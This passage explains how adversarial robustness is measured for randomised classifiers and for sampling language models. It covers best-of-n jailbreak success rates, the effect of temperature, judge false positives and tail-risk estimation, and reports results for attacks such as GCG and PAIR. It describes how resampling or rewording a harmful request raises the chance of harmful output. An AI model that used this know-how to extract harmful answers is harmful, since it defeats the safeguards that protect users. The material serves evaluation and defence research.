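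Sampling noise lowers the stochastic network's measured worst-case score. If the network were right on exactly half of the seeds for every input, and the evaluator ran ten seeds per input, its score at the 95th percentile would be about 20% rather than 50%, by chance alone.

The voting results are the most impressive, but voting requires many runs per answer, whereas the deterministic networks ran once. In the storage example, four deterministic programs that each store a different five items could together recall all 20. The recall network has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible seeds, so a vote over all of them would be deterministic. If that vote succeeded, it would show that combining different runs can help without drawing new seeds. The theorem on fixed-seed votes in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* supports the same point for classifiers.

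Von Oswald and colleagues also show how many runs a vote needs. If the right answer is more likely than the most common wrong one by a margin of Δ, and there are K wrong answers, a vote over more than (2/Δ²) · ln(K/δ) runs is right with probability at least 1 − δ. (Their printed formula swaps K and δ.) Suppose the program in the storage example guesses at random when it has not stored the requested item. It then returns the right five-bit value 27% of the time and each of the 31 wrong values 2% of the time, so 258 runs are enough for 99% reliability. If it instead always returned 00000 for an item it had not stored, 00000 would usually win the vote.

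Von Oswald and colleagues first released the work in August 2024, and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has the same experiments and conclusions. They call the work a first conceptual step and leave larger networks to future work, partly because memory use and running time grow roughly in proportion to m. They suggest that the method could give better guarantees than randomised smoothing, but they did not test this.

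### Randomised and deterministic classifiers

Theoretical results for image classifiers seem to conflict. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier can outperform it. Their own randomised classifier had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. However, the proof assumes that the attacker is penalised for perturbing inputs. The experimental figure is also doubtful, because *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* reports that existing methods for building randomised ensembles are more vulnerable than first claimed.

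Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, explain much of the conflict. They start from a set of deterministic classifiers and choose one at random for each run. In terms of seeds, their main equation is

error with a hidden seed = average error with a fixed seed − average gap.

Each error is the highest an attacker can cause. The gap for an image is how much knowing the seed raises the highest failure probability an attacker can cause. It equals the share of seeds on which some perturbation fools the model, minus the largest share on which any single perturbation does. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call it the "matching penny gap", after matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses.

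The randomised classifier therefore beats every member of the set exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the average and the lowest fixed-seed error. The five-seed toy model does not meet this condition. Its average fixed-seed error is 40% and its gap is 20%, so its hidden-seed error is 20%. But three of its seeds never fail, so an operator who fixed one of them would have no errors.

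In an example where the test succeeds, the lowest error any linear classifier can reach is 1/3, and two different classifiers reach it. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a gap of 1/12, which lowers the error to 1/4.

### With two classes, a deterministic classifier is enough

The randomised classifier in that example is only shown to beat other linear classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well against an attacker who can't see the seed.

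For any randomised classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. To prove this, let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "class 1" on input x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" when p(x) is above t. Suppose t is drawn uniformly at random. On an input of class 1, the attacker's best move is to make p as small as possible, whatever t is. If the smallest reachable value is 0.3, the attack succeeds for 70% of thresholds, and it also fools the randomised classifier with probability 70%. Inputs of the other class work the same way, except that the attacker makes p as large as possible. The average error over thresholds therefore equals the randomised classifier's error, so at least one threshold has an error no higher than that.

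In the earlier example from Meunier and colleagues, a coin toss between two classifiers reduced the error from 100% to 75%. A deterministic rule can reduce it to 50% by predicting the middle point's class whenever either classifier does. The coin toss helped only compared with using one of the two classifiers alone.

The deterministic substitute can take a lot of computation because it requires the value of p(x). For a randomised ensemble, this means running every member and comparing their weighted vote with a threshold. For a classifier with noise added to its input, the substitute is a version of randomised smoothing in which the threshold need not be one half, and estimating p(x) takes many runs. A model that runs once with a new seed may therefore still be the better choice when computation is limited.

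Pinot and colleagues proved in 2019 that adding noise to any layer of a network limits how far an attack can shift the distribution of its answers. The limit gets tighter as the noise grows relative to the change the perturbation causes at that layer. But a bound on a noisy network's losses doesn't show that the best deterministic network would have higher losses.

### With more than two classes, randomness can win

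The threshold argument fails with three or more classes, because an attacker can lower the probability of the correct class in several ways, and each may favour a different wrong class. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) compares the best possible randomised classifier with the best possible deterministic one, without restricting either to a particular kind of model.

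In their simplest example, five equally likely points, each from a different class, form a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbouring points to the same position, where a deterministic classifier can be right for only one of them. The classifier therefore can't protect two neighbours, so it protects at most two of the five points and its error is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can give each of the two classes probability 1/2 at every shared position, which makes its error 1/2 on every point.

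No randomised classifier does better. At each shared position, the success probabilities of the two neighbours add up to at most 1. There are five such positions and each point belongs to two of them, so the five success probabilities add up to at most 2.5.

The advantage can be much larger. Suppose n points from different classes are all the same distance apart, and an attacker can move any two of them, but no three, to the same position. (This is possible in at least n − 1 dimensions.) A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, while a randomised one can be right half the time on every point. For ten points, the worst-case error rates are 90% and 50%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that the advantage can come arbitrarily close to 50 percentage points.

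They also prove that a random seed can give an advantage only if at least one of three patterns of overlap is present. The first is a group of points in which every two can reach a common position but the whole group can't. The second is a ring of four or more points in which only neighbours overlap, and the third is a ring of four or more in which every two points overlap except neighbours. Having one of these patterns does not guarantee an advantage. In a ring of four equally likely points where only neighbours overlap, a deterministic classifier can protect two opposite points, for an error of 1/2, and randomizing does not lower that error.

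All of these patterns require images of different classes that an attacker can turn into the same image. Standard robustness tests are meant to exclude such overlaps by choosing ε small enough that a perturbation doesn't change the true label, since one image can't have two true labels. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that without overlaps, the best deterministic and randomised classifiers both have zero error. In such tests, randomness can therefore help only because real networks fall short of the best possible classifier, through limited size or imperfect training. Testing whether it helps a particular model requires comparing the model's error under a strong hidden-seed attack with the errors of its individual seeds and of deterministic networks that use the same amount of computation.

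## How is this measured for language models that sample their answers?

Researchers mostly score image classifiers on single runs or votes, but they more often test language models against an attacker who resubmits a harmful request. They count the request as a failure if any one of several answers is harmful.

### Greedy and sampled answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token i and turns the scores into probabilities:

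pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature. When the model samples, it draws the next token from these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score.

Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses a request, only two tokens are possible, and the token that leads to a refusal scores 4 points higher.

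| Temperature | Chance that one answer complies | Chance that at least one of 50 complies |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 60% |

Greedy decoding is the natural baseline for language models because it makes the model deterministic without requiring a choice of seed. It picks the most likely token at each step, so its answer can differ from most sampled answers. If "Sure" has a probability of 40% and three refusing tokens have 20% each, the greedy answer complies even though 60% of sampled answers refuse. In practice, the two methods can give similar results on average. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found harmful content in 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single sampled answers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

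Greedy answers can also vary slightly from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the mean rate at which models flipped between refusing and complying was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Rounding differences in the hardware could cause the flips at temperature 0, but so could an inconsistent judge.

### Success over n answers

The attack success rate over n answers is the share of requests for which at least one of n sampled answers is harmful. If each answer to a request is harmful with probability e, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is 1 minus the survival rate defined earlier.

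An evaluator can estimate this chance from m saved answers, of which c are harmful, as long as m is at least n:

1 − C(m − c, n)/C(m, n).

C counts combinations as before, so the fraction is the share of sets of n saved answers that contain only harmless ones. If the evaluator fixed m in advance, every set of n saved answers is a fair sample, so the estimate is unbiased.

With m = 100, c = 3 and n = 50, the share of sets with only harmless answers is (50 × 49 × 48)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.12, so the estimated success rate is 0.88, compared with 0.03 for a single answer. Substituting c/m = 0.03 for e in 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ gives 0.78. This shortcut underestimates the success rate on average, because (1 − e)ⁿ is convex in e and noise in the estimate of e therefore raises the average of (1 − e)ⁿ.

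No unbiased estimate exists when n is larger than m, so forecasts beyond the number of saved answers need further assumptions.

The definition also assumes that the attacker can recognise the harmful answer. Some evaluations instead use a separate scoring model to pick one of the n answers, and the judge rates only that one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested both versions in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat success on one answer and success over many as different quantities, and liken mixing them up to comparing patients' three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

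Raising the temperature can increase the success rate of repeated sampling while barely changing that of single answers. On 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of single answers hardly changed with temperature except at the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts spread over a much wider range as the temperature rose. Repeated sampling gains more when more prompts have a small but real chance of success. Data from Beyer and colleagues fit this explanation. They sent 100 unmodified harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. With one answer per request, the model gave a harmful answer to 12% of them at both temperatures. With 100 answers per request, the rates were 44% at 0.7 and 56% at 1.0.

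### The judge's mistakes

Nobody can read millions of answers, so evaluators use a program, the judge, to decide which ones are harmful. Its false positives add up over repeated samples, as the model's failures do. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes if the model gave 50 harmless answers to each. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge instead misread every answer to 1% of the requests and no others, the figure would stay at 1%. An evaluator therefore can't predict the share of wrongly counted requests from the judge's error rate on single answers alone.

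Nguyen and colleagues also show that the measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. They asked Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests without any attack. With one answer per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, the success rate was 100% for a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 80% for a trained classifier, and 50% for a language model with detailed scoring instructions. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the answers without refusal phrases were incoherent.

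The paper's settings include a seed of 0, but the seed must have changed between calls, or the 100 answers to a request would have been identical. The paper doesn't explain how the seed was changed.

Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 answers that their judge had labeled harmful. The judge was correct on 59% of the greedy answers. It was correct on 54% of the answers that were the only one labeled harmful for their request, where a mistake would change the result.

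They then corrected their success rates and found that repeated sampling still had a large effect. For one attack on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the correction lowered the success rate over 50 answers only from 73% to 70%, because most successful requests had several harmful answers. This correction is probably too small if the judge tends to misread the same kind of answer every time. Their single-answer corrections also don't match the stated precision. They say they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, which would reduce 25% to 15%, but their table has 20%.

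### How much repeated sampling adds

In their main experiment, Beyer and colleagues measured how much the usual test, which uses one greedy answer, underestimates an attacker who can sample. They ran five existing attacks on four open-weight models, two of which had extra defences, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They saved the prompt from every step of each attack, sampled answers to it at a temperature of 0.7, and counted a request as a success if any answer scored above 0.5 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1.

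One study compared attacks at equal total computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), counting both the search for a prompt and the sampling of answers. Sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points over one greedy answer. Attacks with sampling could also match the greedy results with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

These gains are possible because sampling an answer takes little compute. One step of GCG, a widely used attack, takes about as much as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens, so an attacker who runs 249 steps instead of 250 can sample another 92 answers within the same budget. Matching FLOPs hardly limits the number of attempts, which matters if the real attacker pays per query or risks losing an account. The budget formula also omits the compute used by the judge that finds the harmful answer.

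The 37 points are the difference between one attempt and many, and the additional risk comes from being able to try again. They don't show that a single sampled answer is less safe than a greedy one, and the similar rates for single answers (14.1% and 16.4%) suggest that it isn't.

Beyer and colleagues also tested whether the attacks improved their prompts. They sampled 50 answers to the prompt from each step and compared the success rate with that of the first step. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, an attack called PAIR consistently improved their prompts. Since PAIR samples a new answer at every step, part of its apparent progress comes from having more attempts. An evaluator can detect this by sampling as many answers to the unmodified request as the attack samples, a baseline that Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

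The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. The table shows success rates in per cent for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Gemma, 1 answer | Llama, 1 answer | Gemma, 50 answers | Llama, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61 | 71 | 96 | 96 |
| BEAST | 9 | 21 | 27 | 52 |
| GCG | 25 | 32 | 73 | 65 |
| PAIR | 18 | 12 | 44 | 36 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37 | 37 | 84 | 68 |

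Under GCG, Gemma is safer than Llama with one answer per request but less safe with 50. Llama's harmful answers are concentrated on fewer requests, while Gemma gives them occasionally on many. The GCG gaps of 7 and 8 points are small for 100 requests, since each would have a standard error of about 6.5 points if the models had received separate requests. Another table in the same paper, from a comparison of attack objectives, also shows the reversal under GCG, with 20% for Gemma and 37% for Llama with one answer, and 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama with 50. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but the reversal may still be specific to GCG, because none of the other four attacks fully reverses the order.

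### Harmful answers that almost never appear

Fifty answers are few compared with the number of queries a popular model receives. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any attack and sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

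| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many answers, even a very good judge could produce large errors. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would make 63% of requests look like successes. The Olmo result suggests that the actual rate was lower. If false positives were independent and equally likely for every answer, a rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have produced a success rate higher than Olmo's 17.9%. At that rate, false positives could account for at most 18 of the 74 points for Llama 3.1 8B. However, a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

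The greedy rate for Llama 3.1 8B is a tenth of the 16% that Beyer and colleagues measured for the same model without an attack. The two groups used different requests and different thresholds for the judge's score, so even greedy baselines from different papers aren't comparable.

Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper estimate based on importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Let p(a) be the probability of answer a under the original model, q(a) its probability under the copy, and h(a) equal 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

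probability of a harmful answer = average of h(a) · p(a)/q(a) over answers drawn from the copy.

For example, suppose 0.01% of the original model's answers and 10% of the copy's are harmful, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the copy. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. Counting each of these as 1/1,000 of an answer gives the correct estimate of 0.01%. With 500 answers from the original model, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

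In their tests, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling produced no harmful answer, so the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, are unconfirmed. If the copy rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low, even though it is correct on average. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

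A model that rarely gives a harmful answer to one wording of a request may do so far more often for a similar wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to attack the target model. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst rewording.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

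Some researchers forecast failures over more requests than they tested. If a share s of requests has a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that n random requests include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. Estimating s is hard when such requests are rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the highest failure probabilities in a test set. According to Angell and colleagues, the paper used the probability of one fixed harmful answer in place of the failure probability, because sampling took too much compute.

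Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their own estimates and accurately predicted the worst cases in held-out data. But they describe splitting 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, which would put versions of the same request in both the held-out data and the rest, so forecasts for new requests could be less accurate.

Others forecast the effect of more attempts on the same requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success probabilities vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S is the success rate over n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

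1 − (1 − S) · (n/N)^α.

The parameter α depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero, and a smaller α means that S grows more slowly with additional attempts. With S = 70% at 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 88%. If all requests were equally vulnerable, the forecast would be almost exactly 100%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate over 1,000 attempts. Their abstract gives an average error of 1.66 points and their introduction gives 1.25, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Under the beta assumption, every request eventually gets a harmful answer. If the model never gives a harmful answer to some requests, the forecast will be too high for large numbers of attempts.

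### Variation in the answers and in the attack

Feng and colleagues draw a new attack prompt and a new answer for each attempt. This is realistic for an attacker who varies both, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model's seed from that of the attack's seed. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of single attempts. Every prompt it produces might work 10% of the time, or one prompt in ten might always work and the others never. If each attempt uses a new prompt, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65% in both cases. If all ten answers are sampled from a single prompt, that probability is still 65% in the first case but only 10% in the second.

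An evaluator can separate the attack's randomness from the model's by running the attack with several seeds and sampling several answers to each resulting prompt. *The Great Pretender* varied the attack seed separately in this way. Beyer and colleagues compared sampling all answers from the final prompt with spreading them over prompts from different steps of the attack. They found only small differences, so most of the gain in their experiments seems to have come from the model's randomness.

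Success rates also vary with the attack's settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found that other settings of the same attack succeeded on requests where the best single setting failed. They recommend reporting the spread of success rates across settings. That spread doesn't measure how often the model would fail if someone sent it the same prompt repeatedly.

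Nguyen and colleagues point out that 100 answers from one run of an attack are not 100 repetitions of the experiment. The 100 answers show how the model's responses vary for the prompts that this run produced, but another run could produce easier or harder prompts.

### What papers report

Papers that report an "attack success rate" compute it from very different numbers of answers. Beyer and colleagues list the usual practice for more than a dozen attacks. Many papers use one answer at the end of the search. Two others average over 25 and 114 answers respectively, which estimates the success rate of a single attempt more precisely. Best-of-N counts a request as broken if any of up to 10,000 attempts succeeds.

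Refusal rates in system cards, the safety reports that laboratories publish with their models, are equally hard to interpret without the number of answers per request and the rule for combining them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts. Evaluators can compute this curve from one set of saved answers with the formula given earlier, and readers can find the value for the number of attempts they consider realistic. Evaluators also need to state the temperature, the judge and its error rate, and whether each attempt used a new prompt.
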